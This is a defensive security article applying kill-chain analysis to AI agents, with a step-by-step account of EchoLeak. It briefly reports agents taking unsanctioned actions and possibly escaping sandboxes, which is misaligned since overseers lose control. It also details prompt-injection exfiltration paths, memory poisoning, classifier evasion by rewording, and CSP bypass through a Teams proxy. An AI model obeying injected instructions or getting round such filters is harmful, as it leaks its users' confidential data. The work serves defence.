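# Kill-chain analysis of attacks on AI systems: finding the steps where a structural control stops the attack

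## Kill chains and AI agents: the background

A kill chain describes an attack as the sequence of stages it must complete to reach its goal. Security analysts use it to find the stages where a defender can stop the attack. They developed the method against human intruders in company networks and now also apply it to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools, data and memory so that their output causes actions. If an agent processes a stranger's email while it has access to its owner's files, the stranger can attack the owner by sending a message. In such a system, analysts look for steps where the attacker needs something that only the defender can grant.

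### From targeting doctrine to network intrusions

The term "kill chain" comes from the United States armed forces. Their targeting doctrine breaks a strike into six steps: find a target, fix its location, track it, target it with a suitable weapon, engage it, and assess the effect (summarised in Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, 2011). The sequence is called a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. The US Air Force used it to look for gaps in its own surveillance and reconnaissance and to decide which systems to develop first. Other analysts wrote out the enemy's chain. One model covered attacks with improvised explosive devices, from the attackers' funding to the attack itself, so that defenders could work against each stage.

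Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin worked for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin and were concerned with patient, well-funded groups seeking military and industrial secrets. They argued that conventional incident response wrongly assumes that the response should start after an intruder gets in, and that the intrusion was caused by a fixable flaw. This approach helps little against a group that returns month after month, sometimes exploiting flaws that no vendor has patched. They proposed listing everything such a group has to do, starting well before the first malicious email arrives, along with the defender's options at each stage.

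They borrowed six verbs for the defender's options from US doctrine on information operations: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. Their matrix has a row for each stage of the intrusion and a column for each verb. At the exploitation stage, for example, when the attacker's code starts to run, intrusion-detection software on the machine can detect the exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and a patch denies it altogether. Data execution prevention, which refuses to run code from memory reserved for data, can disrupt the exploit once it has begun.

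| Stage | What the attacker does | Defences in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets, for instance by collecting email addresses from conference websites | Detect: web analytics. Deny: firewall rules |
| Weaponisation | Packs an exploit and a remote-access program into a file such as a PDF | Detect: network intrusion detection. Deny: network intrusion prevention |
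| Delivery | Gets the file to the target, by email attachment, website or USB stick | Detect: a vigilant user. Deny: proxy filter. Disrupt: in-line antivirus. Degrade: queuing |
| Exploitation | Triggers the code through a software flaw, or by tricking the user | Detect: host intrusion detection. Deny: patch. Disrupt: data execution prevention |
| Installation | Installs a backdoor, to keep a presence on the machine | Detect: host intrusion detection. Deny: a "chroot" jail, which confines a program to one part of the file system. Disrupt: antivirus |
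| Command and control | Has the infected machine connect out to a server that the attacker runs | Detect: network intrusion detection. Deny: firewall rules. Disrupt: network intrusion prevention. Degrade: a tarpit, which slows connections down. Deceive: redirected domain lookups |
| Actions on objectives | Collects and extracts data, damages it, or moves on to other machines | Detect: audit log. Degrade: limits on network capacity. Deceive: a honeypot, or decoy system |

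Hutchins and colleagues left the "destroy" column and several other cells blank. They wanted defenders to look for blanks in their own versions of the table and use them to plan spending.

The best-known claim in the work is that "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary". This is logically sound if the attack needs every stage on the list. But it holds only for a single attempt, and these groups made many, so Hutchins and colleagues wanted far more than one mitigation. They illustrate why with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover a new exploit inside the file. In March the group returns with the same exploit but new packaging and new delivery infrastructure, and the defences at those two stages no longer work. At least one mitigation is in place each time, but only a few are in March. By June the defenders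 have detections and mitigations at every stage from weaponisation to command and control.

### Three emails in March 2009

The paper's real case is a better test of the method because one of the attempts used an exploit the defenders had never seen. On 3 March 2009, Lockheed Martin's incident response team found a suspicious PDF attached to an email sent to five users. The email was about an American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics conference and purported to come from one of the institute's employees. The PDF exploited a flaw in Adobe's software that Adobe had documented on 19 February but did not patch until 10 March. Opening the file would have displayed a harmless form copied from the institute's website while installing a backdoor, which would then have reported to a control server through valid web requests.

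A second email followed a day later, about a missile defence conference. The subject, the recipients and the internet address from which the sender had connected to the webmail service were new. The sender's email address, the exploit, the installer, and the algorithm and key that encrypted the hidden files were the same. The defenders used the repeated features to block the email, and they recorded the new ones.

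The third attempt, on 23 March, looked like the work of somebody else. The email had a new sender, new recipients, the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup", no message text, and a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw Microsoft did not yet know about. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and patched it on 12 May, so patching could not have protected against the exploit for seven weeks.

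The attempt failed anyway. The attacker had connected to the webmail service from the same internet address as in the second attempt and had encrypted the hidden files with the same algorithm, though with a different key. The installer and the backdoor were identical to the earlier ones, and the backdoor would have called the same control server. Hutchins and colleagues report that they stopped the intrusion on delivery, before the backdoor could call that server, so they did not need to block the call. They do not say which of the overlaps allowed them to stop it.

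### Habits and dependencies

The attacker had no technical need to reuse any of this. Hutchins and colleagues explain that building new tools and infrastructure for every attempt would soon become uneconomical. They also admit that the advantage reuse gives defenders can be fragile. If the defenders had watched only for what happens after a machine is compromised, a different backdoor and installer would have been enough to get past them.

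Cloppert is even franker in *Security Intelligence*, which describes a six-stage version of the chain and was written for SANS, a security training institute. He writes that defenders exploit the "human tendencies and technical limitations" of their adversaries, and he ranks the traces that attackers leave by how hard they are to change. An attacker can replace a forged sender address at will. An open mail relay that nobody else uses takes longer to replace, though Cloppert thinks even that is fairly easy. The ranking is useful for detection, but the attacker can change everything on it, so a defence that relies on it works only until the attacker's habits change.

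A dependency is anything a step needs in order to succeed, such as a permission, a channel, a service, a stored file or a person's click. The attacker can supply some dependencies, as this attacker supplied the control server, but the defender controls others. The March 2009 backdoor needed a machine inside Lockheed Martin's network to be able to open a connection to an arbitrary server outside it, which the attacker could not grant.

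If a firewall blocks only the control server's known address, the attacker can rent another server and carry on. An allowlist, which permits outgoing connections only to listed destinations, would block the new server too. Both measures would go in the same cell of the matrix, under "deny" in the command and control row, as "firewall ACL" (a set of firewall rules). A defender can therefore fill in the whole matrix and still depend, at every stage, on the attacker repeating known methods.

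The allowlist acts on a chokepoint, which is a dependency that the attacker does not control, that the defender can withhold, and without which the attack path fails. Each of these conditions needs checking in each case. For example, an attacker can get around the list if a permitted destination will pass data on to strangers. Withholding a dependency also restricts legitimate use. Lockheed Martin could hardly have limited every employee's browser to a short list of websites, but an agent with one narrow job may need only a handful of destinations. This is one reason to expect more usable chokepoints around agents than around people.

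### Agents, harnesses and prompt injection

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe an agent as a language model surrounded by external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Ordinary software called the harness connects these parts. It assembles the model's input, holds credentials such as passwords and access tokens, and carries out the model's tool calls. The context is all the text and other input that the model processes when it produces its next output.

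Suppose a sales manager has connected an agent to her mailbox and asks it to summarize the morning's messages. The harness puts the system prompt (the standing instructions of the company that operates the agent), the manager's request and the text of the messages into the context. The model then produces text. If that text is a request to use a tool, such as one that searches her company's files for a customer's name, the harness runs the search with the manager's credentials, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a summary. The model only produces text throughout, and the harness opens any files or network connections.

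Now suppose one of the messages comes from an outsider and contains a passage asking the assistant to send the current price list to an outside address. If the model treats the passage as part of its task, it will produce a request to search for the price list, then a request to send an email. Every action runs under the manager's name and within her permissions.

This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that a model reads so that it follows the attacker instead of its user or operator. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a seven-stage chain for attacks on AI systems, traces the term to the programmer Simon Willison in September 2022. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in. In the indirect form, which the mailbox example shows, the attacker plants them in material that the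 application will fetch, and the user is the victim. The six agencies warn that a web search can also bring hostile text into the context, and Brodt and colleagues add that images and audio can carry instructions.

Unlike the intruder of March 2009, this attacker needs no backdoor, control server or flaw in PowerPoint. The attack does need a harness that will search the files at the model's request and email the result to a stranger, and the sender of the message can't supply either of those capabilities.

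### Why a model cannot keep instructions apart from data

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained in December 2025 why nobody should count on making the model ignore instructions that arrive in an email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research, starts with SQL injection, the older attack. A website that builds database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types can end up running the visitor's text as a command. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database engine can never interpret the text as an instruction.

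A language model has no such separation to enforce. It predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far, and in David C's phrase there is "only ever 'next token'". His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model receives that line in the same stream of text as the recruiter's instruction. Developers can train a model to prioritise the operator's instructions, mark untrusted passages as data, or try to detect injections before they reach the model. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. He thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has. His judgement is based on how current models work and doesn't prove that future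 models will have the same weakness, but defenders have to protect the models in use now.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security writing, a confused deputy is a high-privilege program that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually repair such a program, but he sees no equivalent repair for a language model. He therefore advises designers to assume that a successful injection does as much damage as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. He adds that a language model may be the wrong choice if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

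Official advice has since taken the same position. The six agencies' guidance of May 2026 includes a confused-deputy scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance, email and contract systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. On 20 August 2026 the NCSC published interim advice after several incidents of unsanctioned activity by AI models. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or an agent framework, to deny network connections by default where possible, and to use allowlists for the connections an agent needs. Formal guidance is still in preparation and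 will replace the interim advice.

In the Lockheed Martin matrix, the "deny" entry for exploitation is a patch, and prompt injection has none. Defenders can make exploitation harder, but to be sure of stopping the attack they need controls at other stages.

### Structural and probabilistic controls

A structural control is enforced outside the model and blocks a class of actions whether or not anyone has recognised the attack. If the sales manager's harness blocks email to all addresses outside the company, the price list cannot leave the company by email, however cleverly the outsider worded the message.

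A probabilistic control, such as a classifier or safety training, stops some attacks and misses others. Examples include a filter that scans the manager's incoming mail for injected instructions and a sentence in the system prompt telling the model to ignore them.

People often mistake that last kind of measure for a firm rule because it is written like one. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute address this mistake in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026). Their example is an agent whose system prompt tells it to show each user only what that user has clearance to see. Someone who persuades the agent to ignore this instruction can see the rest. Rittenhouse and Johnson would apply the user's permissions when the system retrieves the records, so that forbidden records never enter the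 context and the model cannot reveal them. "The model is never the control," they write, and the pattern they rank as most critical is refusing tool calls by default.

Like the 2009 defence, filters that look for known attacks work only while the next attack resembles the last. The weakness is worse for these filters because rewording a paragraph is much easier than writing a new backdoor. David C warns against blocking known phrases because an attacker can rephrase an injection in endless ways. He still finds probabilistic measures useful. Marking external text as data lowers the success rate, and an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right, so a defender who logs failed tool calls may notice the early ones.

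Structural controls can fail too, because they are software that people write and configure. The NCSC's August advice warns that agents may discover weaknesses in the controls around them and escape from a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. Unlike a classifier, a faulty firewall rule fails every time an attacker uses the gap, but a defender can find the mistake by inspecting the rule and correct it.

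## Breaking an attack into steps

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI office assistant that can read mail and web pages, search company files, keep a memory between sessions, fetch web addresses and send mail. The assistant has the permissions of the employee using it, and its answers appear in a chat window in that employee's browser. The company wants to know how an outsider could use the assistant to steal a confidential file, such as one containing the price it plans to bid for a contract.

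### Starting from the harm

The analyst first states the harm as something a person could check, here "an outsider has the contents of the file." "Prompt injection" is too vague, because an injection may cause no harm. "The assistant emails the file to a stranger" is too narrow, because it leaves out leaks by other routes. *ATLAS* (2020), a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, describes one such leak. Researchers opened a ticket on a company's public support portal and put instructions in it. When a support engineer asked an AI model for help with the ticket, the model collected the details of other tickets and posted them as a reply, where the researchers could read them.

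Next, the analyst finds the last action that produces the harm. The office assistant has at least three candidates: the employee's browser can load an image from an outsider's server, the fetch tool can contact that server, and the mail tool can write to the outsider. To find others, the analyst can check every tool and display for output that an outsider could see.

The analyst works backward from each last action, asking what must be true just before it and which earlier action made that true, until they reach something the attacker can do without help, such as sending an email. Each step then has a condition, an action and a resulting state, which helps meet the next step's condition. If neither an earlier step nor the company's own setup meets a condition, a step is missing.

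Working backwards also stops the analyst from declaring a theft too early. In another of MITRE's cases, a researcher's email led Google's Gemini assistant to find a private document in the victim's online storage and copy it into the chat. The recorded sequence ends with the document being shown to its owner. A theft would need at least one more step, which someone working forwards from the injection could easily overlook.

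The steps leave out the wording of the injection. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how researchers classify prompt injections, estimates that there are about 10^250 possible injected texts of just 50 tokens. The analyst therefore writes "the model follows the instructions in the email" and assumes that some wording will achieve it.

### How fine the steps must be

A step needs splitting whenever two parts of it depend on different conditions. One example is in MITRE's record of an attack on Slack AI, the assistant in the Slack messaging service. A researcher posted a message in a public channel. When the victim asked the assistant for an API key (a secret that lets one program use another), the assistant fetched the key from the victim's private channels and returned it inside a link that looked like a request to log in again. The last step in the record combines the display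 of the link, the victim's click and the arrival of the key at the researcher's server.

That is enough for a history of the attack, but a defender needs to separate the display, the click and the arrival. The display requires software that turns the model's text into a working link, the click requires a person who falls for the trick, and the arrival requires a network route from the victim's browser to the researcher's server. A company can remove the working link or the network route, but it has no comparable way to prevent the click.

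Every tool call also needs to be split into two steps, the model's request and the harness carrying it out. The request depends on the model following the attacker's instructions, while whether the harness can carry it out depends on the permissions the company grants. Writing "The assistant emails the file" merges the two steps and hides the point where a structural control could stop the attack.

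The term "privilege escalation" is also ambiguous. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) proposes a labelling scheme for injections and finds the term used in two senses. In alignment bypass, the attacker gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse. In capability abuse, the attacker uses permissions that the defender has already given the agent, and there may be no refusal to overcome.

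Splitting can stop once all the parts of a step need the same thing. Sending an email involves many operations inside the mail software, but they can stay as one step if one permission covers them all.

### Three paths to the file

The first path relies on browsers loading images automatically. When a page or a chat answer includes the address of an image, the browser requests the image, and the server can record the full address. An attacker who gets text from the file into the address can therefore read that text on the server without the employee clicking anything.

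**Path 1: a hostile email, then an image request**

| Step | Condition | Action | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company accepts mail from outsiders | The attacker sends an email containing instructions for the assistant | The email is in the employee's mailbox |
| 2 | The employee asks for something that involves the email, such as a summary of new messages | The harness copies the email into the context | The attacker's instructions are in the context |
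| 3 | The model follows the instructions | The model writes a request to search for the file | The harness has a search request |
| 4 | The harness runs searches at the model's request, and the employee's permissions cover the file | The harness finds the file and adds its text to the context | The file and the attacker's instructions are in the same context |
| 5 | The model is still following the instructions | The model writes an answer with an image address on the attacker's server and puts text from the file in that address | The chat window has the answer |
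| 6 | The chat window loads images from any address | The employee's browser requests the image | A request containing the text leaves the browser |
| 7 | The company's network lets the browser reach the attacker's server | The request arrives | The attacker can read the text |

The second path has the same first four steps. It then uses the assistant's fetch tool, so the request leaves from the machine that runs the harness instead of from the employee's browser.

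**Path 2: a hostile email, then a fetch**

| Step | Condition | Action | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | As in path 1 | As in path 1 | The file and the attacker's instructions are in the same context |
| 5 | The model is still following the instructions | The model asks to fetch an address on the attacker's server and puts text from the file in that address | The harness has a fetch request |
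| 6 | The fetch tool accepts any address from the model | The harness sends the request | A request containing the text leaves the harness's machine |
| 7 | The network around the harness lets it reach the attacker's server | The request arrives | The attacker can read the text |

The third path starts on the web and takes at least two sessions.

**Path 3: a hostile web page, then a stored memory, then an email**

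| Step | Condition | Action | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker can publish on the web | The attacker publishes a page containing instructions | The page is online |
| 2 | The employee's question leads the assistant to the page, and the fetch tool can reach it | The harness fetches the page and copies its text into the context | The attacker's instructions are in the context |
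| 3 | The model follows the instructions | The model asks to save a new instruction to memory | The harness has a memory request |
| 4 | The harness saves memories without the employee's approval | The harness saves the instruction | The instruction outlasts the session |
| 5 | The harness loads saved memories into later sessions | The employee starts a new session, and the harness adds the memory to the context | The attacker's instruction is in the context of an unrelated session |
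| 6 | The model follows the remembered instruction | The model writes a request to search for the file | The harness has a search request |
| 7 | The harness runs searches at the model's request, and the employee's permissions cover the file | The harness adds the file's text to the context | The file and the attacker's instruction are in the same context |
| 8 | The model is still following the instruction | The model writes an email to the attacker containing the file's text | The harness has a request to send mail |
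| 9 | The mail tool accepts outside addresses and needs no approval | The harness sends the email | The attacker has the text |

Path 2 uses the fetch tool to send the file out, while path 3 uses it to bring in the attacker's instructions. The delay in path 3 makes an investigation harder, because the session in which the file leaves contains no trace of the web page.

The office assistant is invented, but researchers have carried out attacks much like these. McHugh describes EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which an email led the assistant to put confidential data into an image address, as in path 1. The parts of path 3 appear in two of MITRE's cases. In one, a researcher hid instructions in a shared document, and ChatGPT saved false "memories" from it without approval. In the other, researchers emailed a customer-service agent, which sent them a complete file of account owners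 and every record in the company's customer database.

The assistant has two entrances (mail and web pages) and three ways out, and an attack can use the memory or bypass it, so an attacker has twelve possible paths. The three paths above include each entrance, the memory and each way out at least once. A control that stops these three may still leave some of the other nine open, so a real analysis has to check those as well.

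### Starting from a published stage model

An analyst working back from the harm can still miss parts of the attack, such as what the attacker learned beforehand or what happens after the first theft. Published stage models are useful checklists for catching these omissions. The 2011 chain fits the office assistant poorly because it is built around malicious files and backdoors, but several newer models cover attacks on AI systems.

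NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* has the shortest list, with five stages: recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. A loop called "iterate/pivot" covers attackers who use a hijacked agent to poison more data, rewrite the agent's goals or have it fetch new instructions.

Brodt and colleagues divide what they call "promptware" attacks, in which prompts behave like malicious software, into seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement and actions on objective. Privilege escalation here means jailbreaking, or getting the model past its safety training or its operator's rules. Lateral movement means spreading to other agents, applications or users.

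The July 2026 release of MITRE's knowledge base has sixteen "tactics", which are purposes an attacker may have. They are reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, AI model access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, defense evasion, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, AI attack staging, command and control, exfiltration and impact. The tactics are divided into specific techniques, which the case studies link into sequences.

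Path 1 fits the three models roughly as follows:

| Step in path 1 | NVIDIA | Brodt and colleagues | MITRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The attacker sends the email | Poison | Initial access | Initial access |
| 2. The harness copies it into the context | Hijack | Initial access | Execution |
| 3. The model asks for a search | Hijack | Privilege escalation, if the model would otherwise refuse | Execution |
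| 4. The harness adds the file to the context | Hijack | Actions on objective | Collection |
| 5. The model writes the answer | Hijack | Actions on objective | Exfiltration |
| 6. The browser requests the image | Impact | Actions on objective | Exfiltration |
| 7. The request reaches the attacker | Impact | Actions on objective | Exfiltration |

None of the models separates step 6 from step 7 at this level, although step 6 depends on the chat window and step 7 on the network. Path 2 would get the same labels as path 1 throughout. MITRE does distinguish the paths one level down, where it treats data leaving through a displayed answer and data leaving through a tool call as different techniques.

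#### NVIDIA's hijack stage

NVIDIA's kill-chain model clearly separates the moment when an attacker plants instructions from the moment when an AI model reads them. In its worked example, an application answers questions from a database that also collects comments from a public developer forum. The attacker posts a comment containing instructions in characters that the model can read but people cannot see. The application copies the comment into its database, and later another user asks about a related subject. The model reads the comment and encodes internal documents into its answer, and the user's browser sends them to the attacker's server. The attack persists without further effort from the attacker, because the comment stays in the database and the model can read it again when answering the next question.

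The weak point is the hijack stage, which covers four of the seven steps in path 1. One of NVIDIA's remedies for the worked example is to process forum comments and internal documents in separate model calls, so that a hijacked model has no internal documents to encode. This works because the file and the attacker's instructions no longer share a context, as they otherwise would after step 4. An analyst who has written only "hijack" cannot see that shared context and may settle for a more robust model instead.

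#### Optional stages, and reconnaissance after entry

The promptware model covers the stages after injection in more detail, but many of them are optional. An attacker doesn't need to jailbreak the model if the injected request is for something it would normally do, such as searching files. Brodt and colleagues also say that both reconnaissance and command and control are optional. Command and control needs persistence and an application that fetches untrusted data from the internet, but the other stages don't need persistence. Lateral movement widens the damage, but many of their cases don't include it. Only initial access and actions on objective appear in all the cases they analysed.

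Reconnaissance comes third because the model carries it out by following the injected instructions, which must first be in its context. An attacker who plants instructions on a website may not know which application will read them, so the instructions can tell the model to check what files, tools and memory it has and choose the next step accordingly. In the 2011 chain, attackers did this research themselves before they sent anything.

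Brodt and colleagues explain that many attacks skip this stage because the attacker has written the instructions for one application. But that attacker still had to learn how the application works, and the promptware chain leaves out that earlier study. NVIDIA's recon stage covers it, with questions about where outside data enters, what tools the application uses and how its guardrails work.

MITRE has a tactic for each kind. Reconnaissance covers planning an attack, and discovery covers exploring a system from inside. The customer-service case used both. The researchers first looked for support addresses on the company's website and tested whether an agent answered the mail. After it replied, they sent more instructions and learned which file and database tool it could use. A company can limit what its agent reveals to an outsider by email, but if the agent is a widely available product,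 an attacker can study another copy.

#### Using ATLAS

The MITRE tactics separate collection from exfiltration more clearly than the other two models do, which makes it easier to treat getting hold of the file and getting it out as separate problems. The list also covers attacks on other kinds of AI system, so some entries have little to do with an office assistant. For example, "AI attack staging" includes training a substitute model to prepare an attack.

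ATLAS changes quickly, so an analysis should record which release it used. The knowledge base has moved to monthly releases, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). The latest phase of one industry project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. A new filter sorts techniques by maturity, which helps analysts distinguish attacks that people have carried out from those that are only feasible. MITRE also offers Attack Flow, a tool for turning evidence from an incident into a connected sequence.

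MITRE analysts use "chokepoint" in a different sense, to mean a technique that attackers rely on. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, reports that a team deduced these techniques by mapping incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. This is a good way to find where attacks converge, but it doesn't show that a defender can withhold anything there. Every path above relies on prompt injection, for example, which nobody can reliably prevent.

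### Thirty-six promptware cases

Brodt and colleagues applied their model to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They counted how many of the seven stages each one included:

| Stages included | Cases in 2023 | Cases in 2024 | Cases from 2025 to January 2026 | All periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Three | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Four | 0 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Five | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
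| Any number | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |

No case has more than five stages. Only one includes reconnaissance under the paper's definition, and only two include command and control through prompts. In a few others, the attacker used the injection to run ordinary malware, which provided remote control.

The paper gives inconsistent totals for cases with four or more stages. The abstract gives at least 21, and the table adds up to 22. The introduction gives at least 15, which is the number for 2025 and January 2026 alone. A count of the individual cases also gives 22, which is the figure to use. The text also mentions two five-stage cases in 2024, but the table has three.

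The share of cases with four or more stages rises from none of 3 in 2023 to 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in the last period. These figures don't measure how common such attacks are, because Brodt and colleagues chose cases they considered prominent, and many are demonstrations by researchers, who have more reason to publish a new kind of attack than to repeat an old one. Attacks could also do more as the products gained memory, tools and access to other applications. The cases show that people can build longer attacks against real products, and analysts can use them to find paths they may have missed.

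The counts also depend on how one labels the stages. EchoLeak has four stages in the study. One is persistence, because the email stays in the mailbox, where the assistant may retrieve it again. Another is privilege escalation, because Copilot automatically mixed retrieved text into its context. McHugh classes EchoLeak as mainly capability abuse, using access that Copilot already had. If only a jailbreak counted as privilege escalation, the same attack would have three stages.

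A longer chain does not mean a worse attack. In November 2024 someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000. Brodt and colleagues count only three stages in that attack.

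## Recording what each step needs and who controls it

The analyst turns the list of steps into a table of dependencies to find where a defender can stop an attack. Each row lists one thing that a step needs, so a step that needs several things with different owners gets several rows.

| Column | What to write | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Something that could be missing | "The browser may contact any server", which is more precise than "network access" |
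| Controller | Whoever could change it without asking anyone else: the attacker, the deployer (the organisation using the agent), the software vendor, a third party or the user | "Vendor", for the list of sites from which a hosted chat page may load images |
| Substitute | Whether the attacker could buy, borrow or replace it | "Yes, by renting another server" |
| Refusal point | The software or person outside the model that could refuse | "Mail gateway" |

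It is easiest to be too optimistic when filling in the substitute column. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues) describes an underground economy in which criminals assemble new crimes from dozens of components that specialists sell separately. An attacker who lacks a skill or a network of hijacked machines may therefore be able to pay for it. An attacker may also borrow what is missing by using somebody else's service, often without the owner noticing.

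### Costly steps and steps that need another party

An attacker can complete some steps without anyone else's agreement, for instance by renting a new server or rewording an injection. These steps take money or time, sometimes a lot of it.

Other steps require someone else's cooperation. If a chat page loads images only from listed domains, an attacker can't make the browser load one from any other domain. Whoever runs the page has to change the list, or a service already on it has to forward the request.

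The analyst can tell the two apart by imagining an attacker with unlimited money and patience and asking what would still stop them. The answer should name a party and what that party would have to do.

That party can help without knowing it. An employee who clicks a disguised link helps the attacker, and so does a server that fetches any address it receives. The defender mainly needs to know how reliably the party can refuse. Employees ignore many bad links but click on some, whereas a server's owner can program it to reject every address that isn't on an approved list.

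### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. Researchers at the security company Aim Security discovered the attack in January 2025, and the flaw later received the identifier CVE-2025-32711. The main account is *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

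The email first had to pass a Microsoft classifier trained to detect prompt injections. The researchers addressed the email's instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI, and the email passed.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email, which it would do only if the text seemed relevant to an employee's question. The researchers wrote one long email that repeated the instructions under headings about everyday office subjects, so that questions on many subjects could lead Copilot to retrieve it. "Zero-click" here means only that the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question.

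Once the email was in the context, it directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information there, which could come from the chat history, files Copilot had fetched or details loaded at the start of the conversation. The researchers still needed a way to get the data out. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could not send email on its own, so the data had to leave through the answer on the employee's screen.

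The researchers' first version of the attack put the data in a link's address and relied on the employee to click it. Copilot removed external links from its answers, but its filter missed some less common ways of writing them. The researchers then used the same gap to insert an image, which the browser would request automatically.

At this point a structural control stopped the researchers. The Copilot page had a content security policy, which lists the domains from which the browser may load material, and their server was not on the list. They searched the list for a service that would fetch an outside address for them. A SharePoint service would, but only after the employee accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar website. A Microsoft Teams preview service would do it without an invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, Teams contacted the researchers' server, and the stolen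 text arrived as part of the address.

The allowlist worked as Microsoft had configured it. It controlled which server the browser contacted first, but not where that server sent the request next.

| What the attack needed | Who controlled it | Could the attacker buy, borrow or replace it? | Where a refusal could be enforced | Kind of dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company accepts mail from strangers | Deployer | Yes, by using a known contact's hijacked account | Mail gateway, at great cost to normal business | Infrastructure |
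| The classifier passes the email | Vendor | Yes, by rewording it | Classifier | Probabilistic defence |
| An employee asks about a subject the email seems to cover | User | Partly, by covering more subjects | Nowhere practical | Ordinary use |
| Copilot puts outside mail and internal material in one context | Vendor | No | Retrieval software | Infrastructure; Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict this |
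| Copilot can read something confidential | Deployer and vendor | No | File permissions and labels | Infrastructure |
| The model follows the email | Nobody, reliably | Yes, by rewording it | Nowhere outside the model | Model behaviour |
| The image address survives the link filter | Vendor | Yes, by writing it another way | Software that cleans the answer | Incomplete filter; likeliest target of the fix |
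| The page loads images automatically from listed domains | Vendor | No | Chat page | Infrastructure |
| A listed service fetches any address it receives | Vendor | Only by finding another such service | That service, or the allowlist | Infrastructure |
| A server receives the data | Attacker | Yes, by renting one | Nowhere useful | Attacker's infrastructure |

The classifier is a probabilistic defence, but the link filter is harder to classify. It was ordinary software and would treat the same text the same way every time. It would have been a structural control if it had removed every external link and image. But it recognised only some ways of writing them, so the attacker could get past it by changing the text, as with a list of banned phrases. The analyst should therefore classify a filter by what it blocks rather than by how it is designed.

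Willison (2025) explains EchoLeak through three things the attack needs: access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to get the data out. Checking for these three is a quick way to recognise a dangerous system, and he had already seen similar leaks in a dozen products. To stop a leak, a defender needs the finer division in the table, which splits the way out into the filter, the chat page and the Teams service.

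#### Who could have stopped it

Microsoft controlled most of the useful refusal points. Its entry in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, tags the flaw "exclusively hosted service", meaning that the affected software ran on Microsoft's side. Ravia writes that, to the best of his team's knowledge, no administrator setting or change in user behaviour could have prevented the attack. At a customer's firewall, the traffic would have appeared as a browser contacting Teams, which a company that uses Teams could hardly block.

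Customers could limit the damage somewhat. In July 2025 Microsoft (2025) described labels and policies that a company can use to keep chosen files away from Copilot. These would protect the chosen files, but the attack could still take anything else in the context. For customers, the table is therefore mostly a list of things to demand from a supplier or consider before buying the product.

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both classed it as exploitable over the network without privileges or user interaction. Neither score helps to find a chokepoint, because severity scores don't record who could have refused each step.

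#### What the fix removed

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft began repairs in the spring, finished a fix on its own servers in May and published the advisory on 11 June. The advisory rates the flaw critical, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. It also states that Microsoft has closed the flaw, that nobody had exploited it and that customers don't need to do anything.

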